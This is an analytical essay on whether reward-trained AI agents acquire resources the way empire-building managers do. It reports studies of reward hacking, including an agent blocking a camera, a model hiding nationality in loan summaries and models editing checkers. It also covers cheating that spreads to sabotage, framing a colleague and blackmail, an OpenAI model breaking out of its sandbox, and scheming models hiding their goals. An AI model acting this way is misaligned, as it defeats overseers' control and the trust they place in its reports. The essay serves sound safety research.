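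His last objection is that a result about most reward functions is weak evidence about the agent that developers train. He uses his own values as an example, with helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of crimes increases the number of bad ways to assign the values without making him more likely to have one of them.

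The first objection has less force against empire-building than against Thorstad's main target. A coding agent that keeps a second group of machines is acquisitive even if it doesn't want anything like control over humanity. The last objection matters more, because a theorem about most reward functions doesn't show how often training produces a goal that rewards hoarding. Thorstad expects capable agents to learn enough about morality to avoid disaster. This is more reassuring about robbery than about keeping idle machines, which an agent with quite good values might do because the machines seemed useful.

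### Goals that outlast the episode

Developers can set the period over which reward counts, but a model may still learn a goal that extends beyond it. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether models might behave well in training to gain power later, treats this as a central question. He defines an episode as the period over which training can respond to an action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no change to the weights can depend on what happens more than six months after an action, so the episode is at most six months long and may be far shorter.

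Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible, either in those ten minutes or over all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

The period that developers call an episode can also differ from the one that training encourages the model to care about. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* describes experiments, published by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, in which an agent could each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained with one common method learned to take the point, as one would expect if each day were a separate episode. With Q-learning, another method, some learned to give the points away almost 90 per cent of the time.

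Q-learning records the average reward that has followed each action. An agent that often gives points away also often starts the day with 10 points from the day before, so giving points away appears to increase its reward, even though the algorithm ignores future days. Similarly, a training system that left one episode's machines in place for the next might teach an agent to keep them, whether or not its designers intended this.

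Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect goals that extend past the episode. Goals don't normally have a time limit, so a model trained to solve a maths problem in a five-minute episode may still care whether someone solves it afterwards. A model may also measure time in actions or tokens, and a limit of 100 clicks doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours. Or it may start with a mix of habits and short-term desires, reflect on what it wants, and adopt a long-term goal, as some people do after reading moral philosophy.

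He also gives reasons to doubt it. Nothing in training directly pushes the model to care about later results, and training penalises such care whenever it reduces reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a bad score. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalising it when it accepts. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might protect its long-term goal by refusing the offer.

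Training might also lengthen a short-term goal, because a model with long-term plans would work harder for reward. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen easily, because each small change to the weights has to improve the score. He compares it to making tiny changes to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family, to turn him into someone who cares most about the distant future. But he does not rule it out, because small steps through a very large space of possible weights can produce surprising results.

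The evidence does not establish how often long-term goals arise. For acquisitive behaviour, it also matters whether resources carry over between episodes. If the environment resets after every episode, hoarding resources for the future gains the agent nothing and may reduce its reward. An agent with long-term goals can then behave like one with short-term goals throughout training, and differently only in deployment, where resources such as machines and passwords persist.

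### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when training gives an action no credit for later rewards. In ordinary training, an action at step $i$ gets credit for its own reward and for those that follow:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

Their method drops every later reward and adds an overseer's approval, $a_i$, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be:

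$$r_i + a_i.$$

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

The shorter horizon was meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to score well in a way its designers would not want. In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its scores rose while its code performed badly on a separate set of good tests. With the shorter horizon, it received lower scores in training but wrote better code.

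In the second test, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When trained with the shorter horizon, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

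The third test was a simple game in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could score with both boxes if it used one to block the camera. Agents with horizons longer than one step learned to do this, but those that looked only one step ahead did not. Blocking the camera takes extra steps now and allows a higher score later, much like a step of growth in the compounding model.

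The change can make an agent less capable. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate in the box game, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, although some horizons still let it do so without blocking the camera. An overseer will also reject good plans that it does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained only on experts' approval would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because they thought reward hacking did too little damage in those systems to justify the lost capability.

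The method does not stop every kind of cheating either. A model can still cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It may also have picked up bad habits elsewhere in training. The approval also has to come before anyone sees the results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after another model completed the loan task, the agent again learned to pass on nationality through its summaries.

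These experiments show that the training horizon affects which plans an agent learns, at least in small settings. Both tests with language models had only two steps, and none of the three experiments let an agent gain computing time or permissions. Training an agent on approval could even encourage it to acquire resources if the overseer likes large reserves. The agent would then have a reason to make its requests sound useful, as the head of the records department presumably did when she asked for four more staff.

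### Longer tasks

Training episodes are still much shorter than careers. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that, in his own view, reinforcement learning (training by reward) might use episodes of a week or a month at most. He therefore expects that a model that learns to cheat would seek a high score within that period, and he doesn't think it would develop the much longer-term goals needed to take over the world. He accepts that behaviour learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

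Shah's argument is persuasive about ambitions on that scale, but less so about ordinary acquisitive behaviour, because a week is plenty of time to rent machines and use them. Carlsmith similarly warns in *Scheming AIs* that episode-limited goals become less reassuring as episodes get longer. He adds that developers can lengthen an episode by accident. If they change past rewards, a model might learn to care whether anyone will alter its score, which would give it a reason to keep control of the record indefinitely.

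Agents in use can already run for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses models that may act on their own for hours, days or weeks. OpenAI tried one such model internally and told it to post the results of a programming exercise only on the company's internal Slack, although the exercise's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. Earlier models gave up when they could not get outside their sandbox, the closed environment in which they worked. The new model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results publicly.

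The model gained outside access that its users had tried to deny it, but it did so to finish a task, not to build up a reserve. The extra time mattered because it allowed repeated attempts. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Any agent with a bounded mandate can therefore lose track of its limits while still pursuing its goal. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can stop it. It then restored limited access.

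An agent's run can last longer than its training episodes did. A model trained on day-long tasks may later work for a week, and its training would not show directly what it does with the extra time. Operators can extend the period further by saving an agent's notes and leaving its accounts open between jobs. A coding agent that kept idle machines after one job would then start the next with more capacity.

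## Training by reward and the habit of acquiring

Managers' empire-building is usually explained by their desire for the pay or status that a bigger department brings. A coding agent trained by reward may keep idle machines between jobs because doing so coincided with high scores during training, even though it gains nothing from keeping them.

### Paying a manager and retraining an agent

An employer who wants a manager to behave differently usually changes the manager's incentives. In Aggarwal and Samwick's model, giving an empire-builder a larger share of the firm's value makes her invest less, but she still enjoys running a large firm as much as before, so she overinvests again if the incentive is removed. A developer who retrains a model changes the weights that produce its behaviour. The developer doesn't have to keep rewarding the new behaviour, because a finished model usually receives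 no reward in deployment and runs on the weights it had when training ended.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare contracts with reward functions. A complete contract would state what a worker gets for every action in every situation, and a complete reward function would do the same for an AI agent. Nobody can write either. People fail to foresee some cases, decide that others are not worth the effort, and have no way to check some of the things they care about. They may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the terms when they know more.

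The analogy between contracts and reward functions works well for how people write them and less well for how they take effect. An employer may have to pay a worker to accept a new contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers might likewise have to compensate a highly strategic AI for giving up its old reward function, or that the AI might withhold information to prevent a rewrite. But developers can retrain an ordinary model without its agreement.

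Rewards can change people too. Years of praise for winning new posts may turn a manager's tactic into an unthinking habit. But her employer can only wait for such a change, while a developer adjusts an AI agent slightly after every batch of training episodes.

### One update, step by step

Many methods of training by reward use a policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a language model's weights determine its policy. For one action $a$ in situation $s$, the update is

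$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. $R$ is the episode's total reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the usual score, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

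After the grader scores an attempt, the algorithm computes the change to the weights that would make the agent's action more likely. It applies that change if the score was above the baseline and the opposite change if the score was below it. When an episode contains many actions, the algorithm computes a change for each action and adds them up. An action that did nothing useful therefore also becomes more likely after a good attempt, but over many episodes these accidental effects roughly cancel out.

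The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one common way to build a grader. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. A penalty discourages the trained model from moving far from its earlier behaviour, so the result depends on that behaviour as well as on the reward.

Suppose a coding agent can reserve extra machines at the start of each task. In 30 per cent of tasks they speed up the work and add 2 to the score. In the other 70 per cent they stand idle and cost 0.5. The average gain from reserving is

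$$0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

Suppose also that a single weight $\theta$ controls this choice, and that the agent reserves with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. The step size is 0.1, and the baseline is the score without extra machines. When the agent reserves, the gradient is $1-p$, or 0.5. If the machines help, $\theta$ rises by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and the probability of reserving next time rises to 0.525. If they stand idle, $\theta$ falls by 0.025 and the probability drops to 0.494. If the agent reserves nothing, its score equals the baseline and $\theta$ does not change.

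Over many tasks, the average change in $\theta$ per episode is

$$0.1 \times p(1-p) \times 0.25,$$

which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The agent reserves 90 per cent of the time after roughly 530 episodes and 99 per cent after about 4,300. By then it wastes machines in nearly seven tasks out of ten, but it still scores better than an agent that never reserves any.

This agent wastes machines because it uses the same weight for large and small jobs. An agent that can recognise a large job from its description can score higher by reserving machines only when it needs them.

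| Policy | Average gain if idle machines cost 0.5 | Average gain if idle machines cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never reserve | 0 | 0 |
| Always reserve | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Reserve when needed | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If training penalises idle machines, each wasted reservation makes the agent slightly less likely to reserve machines for similar jobs, so it gradually learns which jobs need them. If there is no penalty, always reserving machines and reserving them only when needed get the same score, so no update favours either. The agent's behaviour on small jobs then depends on generalisation, meaning how far a change learned on large jobs carries over to small ones. A developer could create this situation by accident by using a grader that checks only whether the code works.

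The agent in this example has no private benefit. It cannot use the machines after the episode, and the algorithm uses the score only to adjust the agent's weights. Training can still make the agent acquisitive, whereas a manager who gained nothing from a larger staff would have little reason to enlarge it. Reasoning from managers to agents therefore understates the risk in this respect.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt that the habit will always form. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 25 times smaller when the agent reserves 1 per cent of the time than when it reserves half the time, and if the agent never reserves, training has nothing to reinforce.

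### The retargeting result of 2022

The worked example assumes that reserving machines earns more reward. Turner had already tried to show more generally that training tends to favour power-seeking. His 2021 theorems with Smith and others covered only agents that choose the best possible actions, which few trained agents do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theorems to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning by trial and error.

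They replaced the assumption of perfect choice with retargetability. Suppose a training process takes a reward function and produces an agent that reaches an outcome in set $A$ or set $B$. The process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if swapping the rewards of certain outcomes turns any reward function that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ different swaps do this without ever producing the same reward function twice, then at least $n$ times as many of the rearranged reward functions favour $B$ as favour $A$.

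Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys, swords and other items. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One that can also explore the next three rooms can finish with a sword. If the key earns more than the sword, this agent can stay in the first room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. DQN, an older learning algorithm, doesn't train agents well enough to leave the first room, so no change in these rewards would get them to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better algorithms would be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

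Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the 2021 theorems to apply to later ones, and his point that developers do not choose reward functions at random clearly does. In the worked example, the outcome depends on whether the developer penalizes the agent for idle machines, and a developer who has to pay for those machines has a good reason to impose that penalty. Turner and Tadepalli also listed cases their result does not cover, including training that cannot be retargeted and AI systems whose aims match human interests.

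### Turner's argument from reinforcement

Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking does not depend on counting reward functions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without constant supervision.
2. Training will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and that behaviour will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power.
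4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining it.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking acts again and again.
6. The parts of the model that training strengthens will probably come to favour power for the AI itself, as well as for its user.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can, though he has also said only that there is a fair chance it will. In his mild version, an agent buys slightly more computing time than it needs and skims some money into its own wallet. In the severe version, it copies itself to another group of computers and explains that a backup will help it serve the user. He also draws some loose predictions from the argument.

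The worked example satisfies the first five premises, if reserving machines counts as gaining power. The sixth is much harder to establish. An update makes an act more likely in situations like the one in which it scored well. The agent could be reserving machines out of a habit of doing so for coding jobs, a habit of taking whatever is on offer, or a preference for having control. All three could earn the same score in training, so the score does not show that the agent has acquired a preference for control.

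Turner compares his argument with one about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. Human raters approve of flattery, so training reinforces it along with useful answers. The comparison supports the fifth premise better than the sixth, because a model can flatter people out of habit without having their approval as a goal.

Gwern replies that this is just ordinary instrumental power-seeking, arguing partly that every agent must at some level stop weighing reasons and simply act. A muscle contracts on command with no purpose of its own, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. Similarly, part of a model might reserve machines without weighing reasons, while the agent as a whole behaves prudently.

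The muscle analogy shows that a simple internal urge need not be dangerous, but it assumes that the rest of the agent can switch the urge off. On large jobs, an agent that always reserves machines behaves exactly like one that reserves them when needed. The two differ on small jobs, and if training didn't penalize idle machines, the agent may never have learned to stop reserving them there. Gwern's reply doesn't explain how it would learn this.

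Drexler (2026) raises a different objection in *The Resource Frame*, which is that reward does not work like income. He notes that rewards are updates to a model's parameters and do not add up to something the model values. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often. A manager, by contrast, accumulates her bonuses as money and may well want more.

He is right about the mechanism, which weakens the inference from managers, since an agent trained by reward need not hoard machines to obtain more reward. But Turner's argument doesn't require the agent to desire reward. He and his co-author noted in their 2022 paper that reward supplies gradients and does not ensure that an agent will aim at reward outside training. Turner is concerned about the habits those gradients leave behind. Drexler accepts that training by reward can produce goal-directed behaviour, but he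 thinks the risk depends on how people build a system and expects it to be easier to correct than a drive built into every capable AI.

Simple agents sometimes turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and then, in an environment with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model would do this, because it has learned much more about what keys are for. When he asked GPT-4o about the strategy, it explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

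*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how such preferences can persist. Brown and Young trained 108 small agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 went through a second round of training, usually with a different goal. Each agent then faced mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Its choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted, about 90 per cent of the time, which of the two the agent would reach more often.

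The agents kept their preferences from the first round of training after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. The second-round mazes contained only the new goal, so nothing penalised an agent for its old preference. A habit of reserving machines might similarly survive later training on jobs where no spare machines were available. However, the agents were far simpler than language models, and their preference for red crosses was very different from a desire for power.

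### Reward hacking that spreads

Experiments on language models have mostly studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic game in *Countdown-Code* to study how reward hacking starts. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also get the reward without solving the problem by editing either the file that set the problem or the file that checked the answer.

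Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into training by reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. Fewer than 200 of these solutions, around 1.2 per cent, contained cheating. After further training by reward, two of the models cheated on more than 96 per cent of problems in the final test, while a third model of similar size hardly cheated.

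We would expect something like this from the worked example, because reward strengthens cheating much faster once a model sometimes tries it, and a few examples may be enough to start the cheating. The tendency to cheat also carried over to other programming tasks.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained to cheat on programming tasks also faked agreement with their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, obtained a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about two ways to cheat.

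Jose and Stastny then tested the model in other situations. In one, it worked as an assistant at a trading firm, where it could expand its own trading programme by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the firm from introducing a system that would detect misaligned AI. Across these and other tests, misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

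With a short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but in the other tests it behaved about as well as models that had not learned to cheat. The training rewarded cheating with or without the instruction, so reward alone cannot explain the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny attribute it to an association the model already had between cheating and bad conduct. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this kind of instruction in the models they tested, so it may not work reliably.

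Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association beforehand. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Its answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had neither the documents nor the instruction. GPT-4o's sensible answer about keys is therefore less reassuring, because a model's answers about a behaviour can be a poor guide to how training in that behaviour will change it.

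These findings do not transfer directly to spare machines, because none of the experiments rewarded a model for holding more resources than it needed. Most people regard cheating as wrong and a modest reserve as prudent, so a habit of reserving might have milder associations and spread less, though it might also be harder to notice.

### Instrumental goals during training

Yufei He and colleagues created the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether language models trained by reward are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used it to test 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained the relevant kind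 of reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to show instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38% |
| Step 200 of training by reward | 46% |
| Step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The increase began before training by reward and continued into its early steps. Later training more than reversed it, and the number of answers showing instrumental reasoning fell from a peak of 35 out of 76 to nine at the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 36 per cent after the first stage to 22 per cent in the final version. These results count against the claim that more training by reward always makes a model more inclined to seek power.

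They are much weaker evidence about an agent that can rent machines. The model earned reward for correct answers to problems such as mathematics and programming exercises, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that these gave it little direct incentive to acquire resources. The third premise of Turner's argument therefore had little chance to hold. The test also measured what the model wrote about imagined situations, and none of its six categories covers holding spare resources. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers near the peak, compared with 88 per cent at the end, so the size of the early rise is uncertain.

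*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports power-seeking rates between zero and about 5 per cent for each of seven advanced models in system-administration tasks. If training gave these models a habit of acquiring, it rarely appeared in these tasks.

### Correcting the habit

A developer can put an agent through thousands of practice budgets and adjust its dispositions after each one, which no employer can do with a manager. The developer can also penalise the agent for waste. In the worked example, always reserving becomes a losing policy once the penalty for each idle reservation exceeds about 0.86. An agent that can recognise large jobs will still reserve machines for them, but one that can't will stop reserving altogether and lose the benefit on the jobs that needed the machines.

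Penalties work only on things that the grader can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on workers with several tasks, which found that strong incentives for the measurable tasks can harm work on the others. Something similar could happen to an agent that is penalized for holding idle machines but not for holding unused passwords. It would learn to release machines but might keep collecting passwords.

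Motives are harder to correct than waste. Suppose one agent reserves machines because the user's job needs them, while another does so because it prefers to have control. If the machines help, both agents finish the job and earn the same reward, so training may strengthen either motive. Even a grader who reads the steps may see no difference. Employers have the same difficulty telling a conscientious manager from an ambitious one. But a bonus mostly works through motives the manager already has, whereas repeated training updates may give an agent a new preference for control.

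Turner proposes basing some of the feedback on what happens inside the network, not only on the agent's actions or results. Developers can also include tasks in which the two motives should lead to different behaviour, such as a small job with many free machines, or a large one that the user cancels halfway. An agent that reserved machines only for the job would then hand them back. An agent that returned the machines because it recognised the test would go undetected, but these tasks would at least penalise a simple habit of keeping them.

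## Status, evolved motives and what human text passes on

A manager may want a larger department even if it brings her no extra pay, because she likes being in charge or the respect that comes with it. Evolution may have given people these motives, and no AI agent has evolved in that way. But a language model may acquire something like these motives, because it learns from text by and about people who have them.

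### Control and standing for their own sake

People usually gain something from control, so it is hard to tell whether they also value control itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or delegate both decisions to a second participant. More effort made success more likely. Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the other participant to delegate. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between delegating and keeping control.

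Either way, the principal faced a lottery, with certain chances of certain payoffs. The experimenters later offered her the same lotteries with no decision attached, and measured the sure sum that she thought each was worth. If the lottery from delegating is worth $D$ to her and the lottery from keeping control is worth $C$, then control itself is worth

$$v = D - C.$$

Someone who cares only about payoffs puts no value on the right to decide, so $v = 0$. Suppose a principal values the first lottery at 110 and the second at 100, but treats them as equal when the second comes with the right to decide. She is giving up 10 for that right. Most of the principals put a positive value on it.

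This is a mild form of intrinsic power-seeking, and it could lead an official on a fixed salary to resist giving up posts. But the experiment tested only the desire to make one's own decisions, which is different from wanting to run other people's work.

Status is a separate motive. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. Power comes from controlling resources or being able to punish. A supervisor who got his job through a relative may have power over his staff but no status among them. The paper's review of research in several disciplines found that people's health, self-esteem and sense of well-being appear to depend on their status, across differences in culture, gender, age and personality. Some psychologists disagree that status is a fundamental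 motive, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave it out. Critics also point out that wealth and power do not strongly predict well-being, but Anderson and colleagues answer that neither is the same as status.

People also seem to care about having more status than others. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. This kind of motive can drive growth for a long time, because a manager who wants the largest department in the building has to keep expanding it whenever her rivals expand theirs, even if she already has enough staff for the work.

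Whether a manager who wants status tries to expand her unit depends on what her colleagues respect. Anderson and colleagues cite a university research group in which technical skill, not income, determined status, so a manager there would gain little standing by hiring. Dunleavy's senior officials prefer a small agency close to the centre of power, but they may want status as much as any empire-builder. The desire for status leads to empire-building mainly in organisations that treat size as a sign of importance. It can do so there even if pay does not rise with size, as in the civil service that Johnson and Libecap studied.

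Anderson and colleagues give two reasons to expect people to want status. High status helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it still brings attention, influence and access to scarce resources in every social setting. The second reason doesn't require an evolved drive. An AI agent that often did better when other agents deferred to it might also learn to seek deference, though from reward rather than by inheritance.

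### Training compared with breeding

Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that people expect AI to strive for survival and resources because every intelligent creature they know evolved. An organism that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so self-preservation comes first in animals, and each of their abilities developed because it served survival or reproduction. Training selects weights for their performance on a task. The developer stores and copies the weights, so they do not have to protect themselves or gather resources to reach the next round.

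Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, argues in a passage quoted in Boudry's *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct. In them, he says, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so people can choose what the intelligence is for.

Drexler compares AI development with the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders selected cattle for docility and dogs for work or companionship, and many of these traits would be a handicap in the wild. Developers likewise keep the models that people find useful and pleasant. He therefore expects that a model, by default, will apply its abilities when someone gives it a task or a role, without seeking anything for itself. He does not think this makes AI safe, because a system bred to please may harm people by pleasing them, as he thinks social media feeds have done.

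If Drexler is right, AI agents lack one important cause of empire-building in people. His argument does not affect the case for instrumental power-seeking. He objects to that case only when writers assume that every capable system has a final goal and acts on it.

### Hendrycks on competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023) that AI systems undergo natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and multiply, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three because many models exist, companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest, and new models build on old ones.

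Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to whichever agents work best, because otherwise they will fall behind rivals that do. He thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. In nature, selfishness is common and altruism needs special conditions, such as kinship or the prospect of a returned favour. He doubts that these conditions would hold between people and much more capable AI systems.

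The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they leave. Yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. Blind selection favours whatever helps a creature multiply, whereas people can select for whatever they want. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside because it makes little theoretical difference in biology, but Boudry and Friederich argue that it is crucial to whether AI becomes selfish.

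They add that AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because companies borrow improvements from each other, so models do not form separate lines of descent, and because engineers redesign large parts of a system at once.

Competition between companies might still push developers into choices that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want to arrive alive, regulators set standards, and an accident can ruin a company. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses than an aircraft and its engineers understand much less of how it works. For most of history, breeders didn't understand heredity either, and they still produced tame animals, but they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes as well.

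Their reply is convincing about agents that want to dominate people, since almost nobody would knowingly choose one, but it is less convincing about milder acquisitive behaviour. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but a firm may not notice that its coding agent keeps two idle machines, especially if the work arrives on time. Some buyers might even prefer an agent that acquires resources for them at someone else's expense.

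Boudry and Friederich also agree with part of Hendrycks's argument. They think blind selection could return if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, and they would expect it to produce a drive for dominance. They compare this to a domestic animal going feral. Domestication does not guarantee safety either, because people can breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

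A cunning agent might see what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the agent is already selfish, so it cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to an argument from natural selection, but selfishness could have another source. Boudry remarks that thousands of years of breeding have not removed every wolfish trait from dogs, and that cattle still fight for their lives. Those animals inherited such traits from wild ancestors. A language model has no wild ancestors, but it could pick up selfishness from the human text it is trained on.

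### From human text to an assistant's character

Drexler calls this route the mimicry channel. Pretraining text includes the words of many people who want to go on living, pursue power and resources, and make long-term plans. A model that predicts those words well must learn the patterns in how these people think, and a suitable context can then bring those patterns out.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a fuller account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic and say they have found the model useful for thinking about AI assistants, but they do not claim that it explains everything an assistant does. It has three stages that matter here.

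Pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of characters. In one example, a pretrained model helps to write a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has secretly wanted the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's ambition and how it would affect what he does. This doesn't make the model ambitious, just as inventing David wouldn't make a novelist ambitious, but the model has learned how an ambitious person behaves.

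Later training selects among these characters. On this account, each rewarded answer makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would give it. For example, researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. This broader change did not occur when the user's prompt openly asked for insecure code, because writing it then showed only that the assistant followed instructions. The same account would also explain why a short instruction in Jose and Stastny's experiment stopped cheating from spreading.

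Reserving spare machines is more ambiguous, because a careful engineer might do it and so might someone who likes having more than his colleagues. If training rewards the act without explaining it, it is unclear from the persona account which character becomes more likely, and that may depend on the rest of the training. A developer who wanted to favour the careful engineer could explain to the model during training why spare capacity is useful and when to release it.

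The prompt then affects which traits appear. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the opening words suggested a villain. Other researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as flattery and malice. Prompts and training can both strengthen or weaken these patterns, and researchers can change a model's behaviour by altering a pattern directly.

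If this account is right, AI agents could have managers' motives without having evolved them. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits, and they list ambition first. They also cite evidence that models represent the default assistant much as they represent helpful, professional people. Such people usually have careers, and a model that acquires their competence may also acquire some interest in rank, though this is speculative.

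The persona account may also be incomplete. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level through reward alone, with no human games to copy, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from human characters. Marks and colleagues consider several views of how far this applies to language models. On one, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the assistant as an actor plays a part. On another, the model only simulates the character, with no aims of its own. On a third, training builds a simple mechanism that switches between characters to score well, so that the system pursues a goal that none of the characters has. They are unsure which is right. They also think the persona account could become less useful as developers train models more heavily by reward. Any acquisitive habits would then depend more on what earned reward than on what people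 are like.

### Experiments with roles and preferences

If prompts select characters, a managerial title might make a model behave more like a manager. In a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested how titles affect deference. Two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, each rated the sentiment of the same film reviews. Barkett then introduced one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", showed each the other's rating, and let both revise. The junior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials, and the senior copy did so in 24 per cent. The two copies had the same weights, so the labels produced the difference.

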